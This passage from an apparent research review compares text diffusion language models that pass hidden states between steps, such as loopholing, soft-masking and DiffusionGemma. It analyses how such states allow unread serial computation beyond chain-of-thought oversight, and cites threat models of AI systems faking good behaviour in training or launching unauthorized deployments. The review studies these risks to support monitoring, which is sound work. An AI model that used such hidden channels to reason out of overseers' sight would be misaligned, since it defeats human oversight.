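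Loopholing runs the network on those idle steps, but most of its gain does not depend on them. At 256 steps, fewer than five of which are idle on average, it lowers generative perplexity by 43%, compared with 55% at 1,024 steps.

### Extra training computation

More training explains part of loopholing's better perplexity on real text, but almost none of the improvement in the text it generates. Jo and colleagues trained an ordinary MDLM for two million updates, which gave it as many forward passes as the loopholing model had in one million. Its perplexity improved from 23.05 to 22.54, over two fifths of the way to loopholing's 21.90, and it beat loopholing on two of seven other datasets. Its generative perplexity was almost unchanged at 108.22. The comparison favours the ordinary model, which received about 54% more computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

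They also added loopholing to a finished MDLM, contradicting Hersche and colleagues' statement that this had not worked. The new layer normalization started with its gains and biases at zero. Generative perplexity fell from 108.94 to 78.31 after 10,000 updates and to 51.51 after 200,000, close to the 49.13 of a model trained with loopholing from the start. Doubling the training of an ordinary model does not improve this score, so 1% more training cannot account for the first drop. The result also shows that a trained network can learn to use hidden states despite their mismatch with token embeddings.

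Soft-masking's gains also persist in a similar test. Trained with half as many updates as ordinary MDLM, and so the same number of passes, it reached a MAUVE score of 0.596 at 1,024 steps. With the full number of updates and twice the passes, it reached 0.602. At 256 steps, the shorter training run scored higher, at 0.417 against 0.383.

Halving the number of updates makes the comparison roughly equal in training time, but not in arithmetic. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports that an extra pass for a quarter of the examples added 8.3% to the arithmetic but 16% to the training time. In the continued training runs, two-pass updates took about twice as long, so half as many take roughly the same time as ordinary training. The half-length soft-masking run still used over a third less arithmetic than ordinary training.

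The evidence from the fine-tuned models is less clear. With half as many updates, soft-masking's gain on HumanEval at a quarter of the step budget stayed at 5.8 points for Dream-7B, but its gain on MBPP shrank from 5.3 points to 1.2. For Dream-Coder-7B at half the step budget, the MBPP gain fell from 6.4 points to zero. The shorter runs also used only half of the data, so the cause could be either fewer examples or less training with the new input. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of CSRR's gain on GSM8K with LLaDA-Instruct.

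### Less varied text

The logarithm of generative perplexity is the generated text's entropy per token plus its KL divergence per token from the scoring model. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) derives from this that if entropy falls by δ and the divergence stays the same, generative perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ.

Franca and Tong (2026) show in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that the best possible score goes to a generator that always writes the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Even a perfect copy of the scoring model would score worse. They also built a generator that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order. Its generative perplexity on OpenWebText was 19.6, better than all but one of the trained diffusion models they tested. Its sentence entropy was 5.93, higher than that of real text, because this measure only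 counts tokens within each sample and so does not reflect that every sample is identical. Its self-BLEU was 1.000, the worst possible score, and its MAUVE score was 0.004.

Soft-masking reduces variety somewhat. At 1,024 steps, with the full number of updates, sentence entropy falls from 5.450 to 5.357 while generative perplexity falls from 50.46 to 23.53. By the e^δ rule, an entropy drop of 0.093 would lower perplexity only to about 46. But the rule applies to the entropy of whole texts, which sentence entropy measures only crudely.

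Published MDLM results suggest a steeper trade-off between generative perplexity and entropy. Perplexity is about 110 at an entropy of 5.64, and 50.46 at 5.45 with nucleus sampling. If the same rate held, a further entropy drop of 0.093 would bring ordinary MDLM's perplexity to about 34. That reduction is half of soft-masking's improvement on a logarithmic scale.

Comparing models at equal entropy avoids this extrapolation. Pynadath and colleagues recommend doing so with the temperature curves they had used for CANDI. Neither the loopholing nor the soft-masking experiments included such curves, but both cover several step counts, and some of the results happen to have nearly equal entropies:

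| Method | Ordinary model: perplexity (entropy, steps) | With carried state: perplexity (entropy, steps) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholing, masked | 108.94 (5.637, 1,024) | 83.10 (5.641, 128) | 24% |
| Loopholing, uniform | 75.45 (5.537, 2,048) | 56.27 (5.538, 64) | 25% |
| Soft-masking from scratch, equal training compute | 50.46 (5.450, 1,024) | 31.97 (5.448, 256) | 37% |
| Soft-masking added to a trained model | 50.63 (5.447, 1,024) | 35.81 (5.453, 1,024) | 29% |

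Every row still shows a real improvement, but in the first three it is much smaller than the 51% to 61% reductions at 1,024 steps. The carried-state model also uses far fewer steps in those rows, so they probably understate its advantage. The last row is the cleanest comparison because the step counts are equal and soft-masking has both lower perplexity and slightly higher entropy, as it does at the three smaller step budgets. The equal-entropy result of Cardei and colleagues also suggests a real improvement.

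Similarity between samples does not explain the difference for masked loopholing either, since Self-BLEU is nearly the same for the loopholing model in the first row (0.216) and MDLM (0.213). Less variety is also not always a fault. According to Pynadath and colleagues, the middle half of real OpenWebText passages have entropies between 5.37 and 5.55. MDLM's 5.637 is above that range, and loopholing's 5.545 at 1,024 steps is just inside it.

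### Why scores from different papers do not line up

The gap between published baselines extends to entropy, MAUVE and autoregressive models. All the masked models in the next table are MDLM with 1,024 steps on OpenWebText:

| Source | MDLM: perplexity, entropy, MAUVE | Autoregressive: perplexity, entropy, MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 108.94, 5.64, – | 34.40, 5.57, – |
| Franca and Tong | 110.5, 5.64, 0.827 | 35.3, 5.58, 0.925 |
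| Hersche and colleagues | 50.46, 5.45, 0.034 | 12.1, 5.22, 0.760 |

Hersche and colleagues suspect that loopholing's generative perplexities are higher because its masked model does not take the time t as an input. The autoregressive column makes that unlikely, because an autoregressive model has no such input and its score differs by an even larger factor. The difference more probably comes from sampling, since Hersche and colleagues used nucleus sampling, while Jo and colleagues drew from the full distribution with 64-bit numbers for accuracy.

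The MAUVE scores are more troubling because soft-masking's rise to about 0.6 comes in a set-up where an ordinary MDLM scores only 0.034. In another set-up, an ordinary MDLM scores 0.827. Differences in sampling, the number of texts and MAUVE's scaling setting could all contribute to this gap. Nobody has tested soft-masking in a set-up where an ordinary MDLM scores above 0.8, and its advantage there could be much smaller.

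Perplexity on real text avoids the sampler, but it is also hard to compare across models. Loopholing reaches 21.90 and soft-masking 21.47 with two passes over each masked text, while MDLM reaches 23.21 with one. All three figures are upper bounds, and Pynadath and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true value can differ between kinds of model. Better bounds also don't necessarily mean better text. In the short soft-masking runs of Nigam and colleagues, straight-line blends gave slightly worse training perplexity than ordinary masks, but 5% lower generative perplexity at 64 steps, with practically the same entropy (5.584 against 5.585).

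These problems also affect the comparison between soft-masking and CADD, which adds a noisy embedding to each mask. Hersche and colleagues give the following scores for models trained with the same number of tokens in forward passes:

| Steps | MAUVE, CADD | MAUVE, soft-masking | Perplexity, CADD | Perplexity, soft-masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.017 | 0.143 | 55.3 | 41.1 |
| 256 | 0.080 | 0.417 | 49.6 | 32.0 |
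| 512 | 0.140 | 0.498 | 46.1 | 27.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.240 | 0.596 | 44.6 | 24.6 |

Soft-masking beats CADD by a wide margin at every step count, even though its two-pass training computed the loss on half as many tokens. But the comparison doesn't include CADD's entropy, and CADD was trained with four times as many updates and half as many texts in each. Both scores depend strongly on sampling, so one group would need to run both models with the same sampler to test the ranking.

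The comparison with CANDI is weaker still, because Hersche and colleagues read CANDI's scores off a published chart in which the temperature varied, while their own runs used nucleus sampling. They consider the coding results of CADD and soft-masking too difficult to compare because the base models and the test software differ.

### Dream-7B at the full step budget

Soft-masking made Dream-7B worse on five of six tests at the full budget, where the sampler commits one token per step and so never draws conflicting tokens in the same step. Dream-7B also fills the position where its prediction has the lowest entropy, and the coding tests used a temperature of 0.1, so it nearly always writes its top candidate where it is most certain. The small MDLM's sampler chooses positions at random and often has to draw a token where the prediction is uncertain. Sharper predictions can still help that sampler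 at 1,024 steps, which may be why the small model's MAUVE score is highest at the full budget.

The feedback probably does some harm that better agreement between tokens normally outweighs, since a missing benefit alone would not explain a loss. It returns the network's earlier guess as input, which can reinforce a mistake. It also replaces part of the mask, the only sign Dream-7B has that a position is still open. No experiment has measured this harm directly.

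Some of the apparent loss has other causes. On MATH-500, accuracy at the full budget was 45.6% for the original model, 42.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% with soft-masking, so most of the decline came from the fine-tuning. The HumanEval scores are noisy. In an ablation with one training run per setting, ordinary masks scored 57.3%, and soft-masking scored between 56.1% and 63.4% depending on how many candidates it passed on. The loss on MBPP is more consistent, since soft-masking scored below the 58.4% of ordinary masks with every number of candidates tested.

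### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could separate most of these effects. It would compare a loopholing model with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The loopholing model would generate text in two ways. In one, it would carry its state through the run as usual. In the other, it would discard the state at every step and rebuild it from zeros by running the network n times on the current text, with n ranging from 1 to perhaps 64. Each version would run at several temperatures so that they could be compared at equal entropy and equal Self-BLEU.

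If the ordinary model matched the loopholing model under those conditions, extra training or less varied text would explain the published gains. If one rebuilding pass were as good as the carried state, carrying it would only save work that the next step could easily repeat. If quality kept rising with n and only long chains of passes matched the carried state, the gains would come from serial depth. If no number of passes matched it, the state would have to hold information from earlier steps that the network cannot recover from the current text, even though a perfect predictor would not need it.

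The test that replaced the carried state every k steps already covers part of this, but it did not include the repeated passes or the matched entropy. Running the same versions on Sudoku would be a useful check, because each puzzle has only one answer and less varied output cannot by itself raise the score.

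## How much unread computation each pathway permits

People often supervise a language model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This works partly because information in an autoregressive Transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a pass, so a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only as a written token. Reasoning that needs more successive steps than one pass can hold therefore has to go through text, unless a carried state takes intermediate results from one pass to the next.

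Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the plans overseers most want to catch tend to need many dependent steps of thought. Their examples include starting an unauthorized deployment inside an AI company and behaving well in training to gain power later. A model that can do such planning only in text has to leave a record. A model that can also do it in unread computation might still write its intentions down, but it could lose that habit more easily, because developers routinely train against bad behavior they can see. Some harmful acts take little serial reasoning, as the researchers concede, so limiting a model to short chains of unread computation does not rule them out.

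### Depth between readable points

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through anything a person can interpret. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it using circuits. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple gates, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how much work must happen in sequence rather than the total amount of work. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, because the gates can add pairs in parallel.

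A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make very long calculations look shallow. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer language model from Google, the bound is 4,490.

To apply this to a whole run, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in the calculation as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked points. In a diffusion model that passes only tokens from one step to the next, they mark the tokens after every step, so the depth is that of a single pass, however many steps the run has.

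They base this marking on what training optimizes. A text diffusion model learns to turn a damaged text into human text in one step, so the tokens in its intermediate texts should mean roughly what they mean to people. This requires that training makes the output imitate human text and that any incentives for it to do something else are weak. The argument also depends on training with single steps. If training ran several steps before computing the loss, it would also optimize the early outputs to be useful inputs for the later ones.

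A reader can understand the tokens in an intermediate text without understanding the model's reasoning. For example, if one text contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", the reader can tell that the model changed its guess but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that a diffusion model can lack the explanatory value of a chain of thought even at the same opaque serial depth.

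### The natural-language-rooted rule

Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule for which points break the chain. They call a point natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training has taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few special symbols with a clear purpose.
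- Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

They also warn against letting any gradient flow back through the point to adjust the computation before it. Backpropagation, which computes these gradients, finds small changes that make an output more useful to the layers that receive it, but does nothing to preserve the output's meaning to people. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are allowed because their gradients start at the chosen token and do not pass back through it from later layers.

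A developer can apply this rule before training, using only the design and the training plan, but the result does not reflect what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unreadable, its tokens still count as natural-language-rooted. Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954, so depth figures from the two papers are not comparable.

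The papers disagree about whether blends of token embeddings are interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as interpretable when training is unchanged, because the state still consists of tokens and their probabilities. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because a sum of embeddings is an input the model never received in pre-training and has no counterpart in ordinary language. A text can contain the word "cup", but it cannot contain half of "cup" plus a third of "mug". Even if the sum happened to equal the embedding of a real word, it would stand for a combination of words and not for that word.

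With soft-masking, anyone can inspect the content of the state by listing the three candidates and their weights. But Kawamura and colleagues found that models respond to a blend more as if they had multiplied the candidates' predictions than averaged them, so a person who reads the weights as a simple list of alternatives would misjudge their effect.

### Rulings on text diffusion

Sheffield and colleagues apply their rule to several diffusion models in an appendix. LLaDA and Dream get a low depth, because each step receives and outputs an explicit sequence of tokens and masks. Plaid gets a high depth, because its intermediate states are noisy embeddings, which are continuous vectors and not text. CADD and Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also get a high depth, because they pass continuous vectors from step to step along with tokens.

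Despite the low rating for LLaDA and Dream, Sheffield and colleagues suspect that text diffusion is harder to follow than a chain of thought, because the reasoning is spread over the whole text and the intermediate texts can look garbled. They expect large amounts of reinforcement learning to make this worse, and they would accept a definition that also gave token-only diffusion a high depth.

One such definition limits the number of bits a model may output at a time. Added to the present rule, it might allow one token or one sentence per pass but not 10,000 tokens. If it replaced the present rule, nobody would need to judge what the tokens mean. Diffusion language models and models that reason in continuous vectors would then get a high depth. A model that reasons in invented symbols would get a low depth if it wrote only a few at a time, even if nobody could read them. The limit might also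 encourage a model to pack more hidden information into each word.

The number of bits a diffusion step passes on depends on whether one counts the whole text or only the changes. At 15.6 bits per token, a full text of 1,024 tokens holds about 16,000 bits. But in ordinary masked diffusion at the full step budget, a step adds only one token on average. Specifying that token takes 15.6 bits and its position another 10, so the step adds about 26 bits of new information, close to what an autoregressive model adds. LLaDA therefore looks similar to a chain of thought only if one counts the changes.

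### The remedies compared

The table applies the two rules to the main pathways and lists how many bits each pathway carries besides the text, assuming 16 bits per number. The "imitation criterion" is the pair of conditions from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In the "natural-language-rooted" column, Sheffield and colleagues ruled directly only on token-only diffusion and CADD; the other entries are extensions of their reasoning.

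| Pathway | Unread chain, imitation criterion | Unread chain, natural-language-rooted rule | Bits carried besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only, with or without remasking | One pass | One pass | 0 |
| Soft-masking, three candidates | Probably one pass | Whole run | About 95 per mask |
| Loopholing, small model | Probably whole run | Whole run | 12,288 per position |
| CSRR on LLaDA-8B | Probably whole run | Whole run | 65,536 per position |
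| MetaState | Whole run | Whole run | About 1 million in total |
| CCDD with Qwen3 vectors | Unclear | Whole run | 512 per position |
| CADD | Possibly one pass | Whole run | One embedding per mask |
| LADD, latents first | Unclear | All latent steps plus one pass | 16 or more vectors in total |
| DSL-LLaDA | Possibly one pass | Whole run | 1,600 per position |

Some entries are uncertain because Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret imitating text broadly. They include diffusion models that learn to reproduce token embeddings, since those embeddings come from human text. CADD and DSL-LLaDA fit that description fairly well. CCDD's vectors come from a separate encoder and depend on the surrounding text, so they are further from anything a person could look up.

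Loopholing is also a borderline case. Its training makes the final hidden states predict words only at masked positions, but the states at committed positions also pass to the next step. An unread chain can therefore run through the committed positions, even if the hidden states at masked positions count as readable.

The same designs can rank differently by depth and by bits. Under the natural-language-rooted rule, soft-masking and loopholing have the same kind of unread chain, although loopholing carries about 130 times as many bits per mask. A long chain with little capacity can support many successive operations on a small amount of data, but it cannot store many intermediate results outside the text.

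### Counting the layers

Layers are a rougher unit than gates, but easier to count. The small loopholing model has 12 layers, so over 1,024 steps its carried state can pass through 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 layers without becoming text. If only tokens passed between steps, the longest unread chain would be 12 layers. LLaDA-8B has 32 layers, so CSRR allows a chain of 2,048 layers over 64 steps, compared with 32 for the original model. DSL-LLaDA also reaches 2,048 layers with 64 passes.

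The length of the chain depends on the number of network calls, not the nominal number of steps. The soft-masking timing run described earlier made 651 calls, which give a chain of 651 × 12 = 7,812 layers. Loopholing also runs the network on idle steps, and each of those adds 12 layers to its chain.

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer's depth in gates:

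depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden vectors and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. For the small loopholing model, L = 12, d = 768 and S = 1,024, so one pass has a depth of 12 × 67 = 804. A run of 1,024 steps exceeds 800,000. CSRR's 64 steps come to about 150,000. By the same measure, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000.

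A loopholing model with 169 million parameters is not dangerous, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking depth mainly in large general-purpose models. The comparison still matters because a change in design can add depth quickly. They estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by a factor of about 1.22 a year. At that rate, scaling would take about 20 years to match the factor of 64 that CSRR adds in a 64-step run.

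Developers could keep the pathway but shorten the chain by replacing the carried state every k steps, as Jo and colleagues did in their test of reuse. The longest unread chain between replacements is about (k + 1) × 12 layers, or 204 for k = 16. Generative perplexity was worse with shorter intervals, so this form of oversight would reduce quality, at least by that score.

### How training shapes the carried state

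Soft-masking, loopholing and CSRR all stop the gradient at the boundary between steps, so the later loss does not directly train the earlier computation to produce a more useful state. Because both passes use the same weights, an update that improves the second pass also changes what the first pass produces, but the gradient does not account for how that change affects the next step.

*MetaState* sets no such barrier between its four training steps, so the modules learn directly what to store for later use. Training doesn't tie the memory slots to words either, since the only term besides the prediction loss is a penalty on slots whose values grow too large. Among the retrofits for trained models, the concern about backpropagation applies most to MetaState, even though its backbone stays frozen.

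CCDD and CADD avoid the issue by training on single passes, so there is no earlier step for a gradient to reach. Their vectors pass through many steps during generation, but ordinary training never rewards a vector for being useful at a later step. The vectors can still drift from human meanings if developers train the encoder together with the diffusion model, as *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* does.

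Sheffield and colleagues consider a definition that keeps only the rule against backpropagation and accepts any kind of output. Under it, loopholing's unread chain would shrink from 12,288 layers to 12, and soft-masking and CSRR would also have one-pass depth, but MetaState would not. They regard this definition as less robust, partly because a state can be useful for long unread calculations even if no gradient crossed between steps.

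Letting gradients cross between passes has had mixed results so far. Hersche and colleagues tried it in a version of soft-masking that blends the whole vocabulary, but updating the network through both passes took more compute and did not improve perplexity. Loopholing got worse when Jo and colleagues trained it across several passes. MetaState, however, lost about half of its average gain on the Instruct models when gradients were blocked, so developers have a performance reason to let gradients cross in at least one design.

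### What reinforcement learning could change

Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever its intermediate steps look like. In a token-only model, the intermediate text then has to help produce correct answers as well as resemble human writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this effect to be weak in current reasoning models compared with that of pre-training, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could make a chain of thought less interpretable. A diffusion model's intermediate texts could likewise become useless to a reader, even if its one-pass depth stayed the same.

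A carried state adds a complication. Many reinforcement learning methods raise the log-probability of successful runs, which for loopholing is

Σ log p(next text | current text, h),

summed over the steps, where h is the carried state. In a token-only model there is no h, and the sampled texts are fixed once drawn, so each term depends on the weights through a single pass. In loopholing, h also depends on the weights, through every earlier pass. The exact gradient therefore runs back through the whole chain and adjusts early states for their effect on later choices. Developers could cut it at every step, as they do in ordinary training, but they would then be following an inexact gradient.

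Rewards can shape a carried state even when no gradient passes between steps. If a joint diffusion sampler adds fresh noise to its vectors, training can treat each noisy vector as a random choice, like a token, and make the vectors that preceded correct answers more likely. Over many runs, this would favor vectors that help later steps, whether or not they still resemble any word's embedding.

Hersche and colleagues suggest trying reinforcement learning next for soft-masking, to make better use of the richer feedback. Soft-masking's state would be harder to repurpose than a free vector, because each blend has to consist of the network's own top candidates. The network could still learn to give words high probabilities because of how they affect the next pass rather than because they fit the blank. But the sampler would sometimes write those words, so the network could do this only to a limited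 extent without harming the answer.

### Permitted depth and used depth

All these counts are upper limits. The formal definition of depth uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so a loopholing model that had learned to ignore its carried state would have the depth of one pass, even though counting its layers would still give 12,288. A soft-masking model would also have the depth of one pass if training left its maximum blend weight at zero.

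A network can also use its state and still lose the information in it quickly. In the toy loopholing model from earlier, each step halves the sum of the mask embedding and the old state. Any difference between two starting states also halves at each step, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. Even in a chain of 1,024 steps, only about the last ten would noticeably affect the result.

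Depth can be harmless for other reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an ordinary text-generating model with 61 layers, repeats a simple normalization that adds 12,200 to its depth. Each repetition works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their measure. The carried states in diffusion models go through all the learned layers at every step, so their depth can't be discounted for the same reason.

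Experiments differ on how much depth trained models use. The results with longer intervals between replacements suggest that loopholing benefits from a state built up over many steps. But most of the gain from soft-masking in Dream-7B came from the first fifth of the run, and Dream-Instruct kept about four fifths of its gain from MetaState when the memory was reset at every step. In those two cases, most of the gain needs only a fraction of the chain that the designs allow.

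The memory can nevertheless hold reasoning that has not yet appeared in the text. In the test that ranks candidate numbers from MetaState's memory, Dream scored 0.546 on correct intermediate results not yet visible in its answer, compared with 0.349 for the best control. The numbers can therefore be recovered from the memory, but a single calculation could have put them there. Researchers could measure the depth of computation in use by changing the carried state at one step, forcing the sampler to write the same tokens afterwards, and counting the steps until the predictions return to their original values.

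## Whether the carried vectors can be read: the DiffusionGemma tests

A carried state lengthens the unread chain only if people cannot read it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026. The model passes both the tokens and a vector at every position from one denoising step to the next.

### From random tokens to text

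The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token. Google DeepMind made it by further training Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 positions, called canvases. It uses uniform diffusion, so each canvas starts as tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000 instead of as masks.

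A denoising step goes as follows:

1. The network reads the canvas, the carried state and all earlier text, and computes a score ℓ for every vocabulary token at every position.
2. The sampler divides the scores by a temperature τ, which falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the run, and turns them into probabilities.
3. It draws a token at each position and accepts the positions with the lowest entropy, up to a total entropy of about 0.1. Every other position gets a new random token.
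4. The model computes the next carried state, S = softmax(ℓ/τ) × W, where W is the table of token embeddings.

Each row of S is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities at that position. In the next step, a small learned network transforms S, and the model adds the result to the embeddings of the canvas tokens. S is therefore close to a soft-masking blend, but it covers the whole vocabulary and every position.

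A temperature below 1 shifts the average toward the most probable tokens. If the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and "glass" 0.1, their weights in S are about 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07 at τ = 0.8, and about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01 at τ = 0.4.

The sampler chooses again at every step which positions to accept, so no token is final until the canvas is finished. It stops after 48 steps, or earlier if the predictions are nearly certain and have stopped changing, and takes about 12 steps on average. The next canvas starts with fresh random tokens and an empty carried state, so only the finished text passes from one canvas to the next.

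Within a canvas, the tokens can be a poor guide to how far the model has got. In *One Block Ahead*, Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) let DiffusionGemma start on the next canvas while it was still finishing the current one, and estimated how many later passes each early pass saved. Handing over only the tokens saved 0.25 of a pass, and handing over only the carried vectors saved 0.32. The vectors saved just as much when the sampler accepted no tokens during the early work, which left only random words on the canvas. When the early passes ran without carried vectors, they saved almost nothing (0.02).

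### Two depth figures for the same model

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest calculation without a readable point, at a text length of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Depth bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, carried state readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
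| DiffusionGemma, carried state unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure is a worst case. If depth grows linearly with the number of steps, the two DiffusionGemma bounds imply a fixed depth of 11,136 plus 12,435 per step. A typical run of 12 to 16 steps would then have a depth of roughly 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times that of Gemma. The ratios are approximate because the software that computes the bounds also counts a sorting operation that adds no real depth.

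### Cutting the state down to a few tokens

To test whether the lower figure is justified, Engels and colleagues removed most of the carried state and checked whether the model still worked. At every position and every step, they kept either the k likeliest tokens or all tokens with probability above p. They left the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

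They ran the altered model on coding problems, competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Keeping only the top 8 tokens, or only tokens above 3%, was enough to match the unaltered model. Stricter cuts tended to lower the scores.

Eight tokens and their weights take about 272 bits per position, with 18 bits to identify each token and 16 for its weight. The equal shares add very little information because they contribute nearly the same average embedding every time, scaled by the leftover probability. The next step therefore receives information about how uncertain the prediction was, but not about which other tokens were candidates.

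A follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, cut the state to the single most likely token. With the standard sampler, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. A gentler sampler largely prevented this, and the model then kept most of its accuracy. This sampler allowed up to 96 steps, twice as many as the standard one, and used higher temperatures and an entropy limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1. The loops suggest that strict cuts do harm partly by giving the network inputs it was not trained on. However, the extra steps might also have made up for the smaller state.

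These results fit Shen and colleagues' experiment. DiffusionGemma depends heavily on having a carried state, but on these benchmarks it needs only the state's leading candidates.

The cut shows that the discarded part is unnecessary for average scores on those tasks. The unaltered model may still use it on rare problems or for something the benchmarks do not measure. Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems as future work. A developer could avoid the question by deploying the model with the cut in place, so that the state consists of a few named tokens and their weights.

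That would not satisfy Sheffield and colleagues, because any sum of embeddings counts as unreadable under their rule. They consider the DiffusionGemma study worthwhile but doubt that tools for reading internal vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect such tools to become less effective as models grow.

### What the remaining tokens are

Naming eight tokens helps only if the names mean something. Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with up to 1,024 tokens per answer and all 48 steps. They put each token that survived the cut into the first category that fitted:

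- the token that ends up at the same position in the finished text;
- a token that ends up within ten positions of it;
- a token similar in meaning to the final one at that position, defined as one of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding table;
- a token similar in meaning to one that ends up nearby;
- anything else, which they counted as uninterpretable.

With the 3% cut, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories, even in the earliest steps. The carried state therefore consists mostly of guesses about the text being written. With the top-8 cut, many tokens were uninterpretable, especially late in the run. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, so the other seven are included despite having very little probability. These extra tokens may be noise, but Engels and colleagues cannot rule out that they carry hidden reasoning, so the 3% cut gives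 better evidence.

The four categories are fairly strict for rare words, since they cover at most about 1,070 tokens for any position, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. A comma or "the" will match something nearby much more often. Comparing the candidates with an unrelated answer would show how many matches are due to chance.

Matching also measures how closely a token resembles the finished text, not whether it is readable. In their summary of the work, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), Engels and colleagues point out that the unmatched tokens may still be interpretable, for example as alternative readings of a sentence or as intermediate results. An overseer would most want to find intermediate results, and these are the most likely to end up in the last category. Repeating the classification on the harder benchmarks used for the cut would be useful, because the model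 has to reason more there than in ordinary chats.

### Readable states and an unclear algorithm

Engels and colleagues distinguish between variable transparency (understanding snapshots of a model's computation) and algorithmic transparency (working out from those snapshots how the model reached its answer). The cut and the classification concern only the snapshots. The *Technical Report* cites this research as showing that the carried vectors preserve "the model's algorithmic transparency", but Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma is less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models.

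Interpretation is difficult because any position in a canvas can influence any other. When an autoregressive model writes a token, a reader knows exactly which text came before it, but a diffusion model can use the end of a canvas to work out the beginning, as several case studies show.

In one example of non-chronological reasoning, DiffusionGemma estimated the length of its answer before the wording was fixed. The prompt asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model predicted with near certainty that every position beyond 55 would be empty, and the finished answer had 50 tokens.

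In another test, the prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 4 the leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 counted. Over the next three steps the model filled in its reasoning and changed the answer to 8. It does not always correct itself this way, because an early answer can become fixed before the reasoning is complete. When writing code, the model often produced the main loop first and went back later for the variables and comments above it.

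**Smearing** occurs when the model has settled on a word but not on its position. While it was writing a function to check balanced brackets, "bracket" had some probability at many neighbouring positions. Whole sequences can overlap in the same way. At step 3 of the square-number problem, the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of a text with a one-digit answer and a text with a two-digit answer, where the extra digit shifted every later token by one place. A list of the top tokens at each position contains both versions, but a reader has to work out which tokens belong together. Engels and colleagues found smearing between texts that differed in spacing or length, but no convincing case between texts with quite different meanings.

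**Intermediate-context reasoning.** One prompt asked the model to continue a number sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model needed the digit to compute the next terms, but the digit could not appear in the answer. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3, calculated the later terms, and only then replaced the digit with "Gold". The finished text therefore omits a step the calculation depended on, which is visible only in the intermediate states.

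The follow-up study found cases where the second-ranked candidates affect the result. In one test, the model picked a letter and then wrote the letter three places later, usually G and then J. The researchers raised the probability of H at the first position while keeping G in the lead. In one example from the study, the second letter changed from J to K one step later. When the researchers raised several letters at once, the corresponding second letters often shifted together, at a rate above chance. Similar tests with multiplication and absolute values showed no effect.

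The model also used a lower-ranked candidate without any intervention. Asked for a word-level palindrome, it first favoured a sentence about falling leaves, but "All for one and one for all" gradually gained probability and replaced it. Removing the second sentence's tokens from the carried state prevented the change. A monitor that tracked only the top token would have missed the alternative until it ranked first. In both tests the state was still a mixture of nameable words, and the study found no sign of complex reasoning in a form people could not read.

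The order in which positions settle is another clue to the algorithm, and one that the finished text of an autoregressive model doesn't provide. The follow-up replaced parts of the written reasoning with random tokens and checked whether the answer changed. On problems where the answer rarely changed, the model had usually settled on it before the reasoning, which suggests that it wrote the reasoning afterwards to fit. On problems where the answer depended on the reasoning, the answer settled last.

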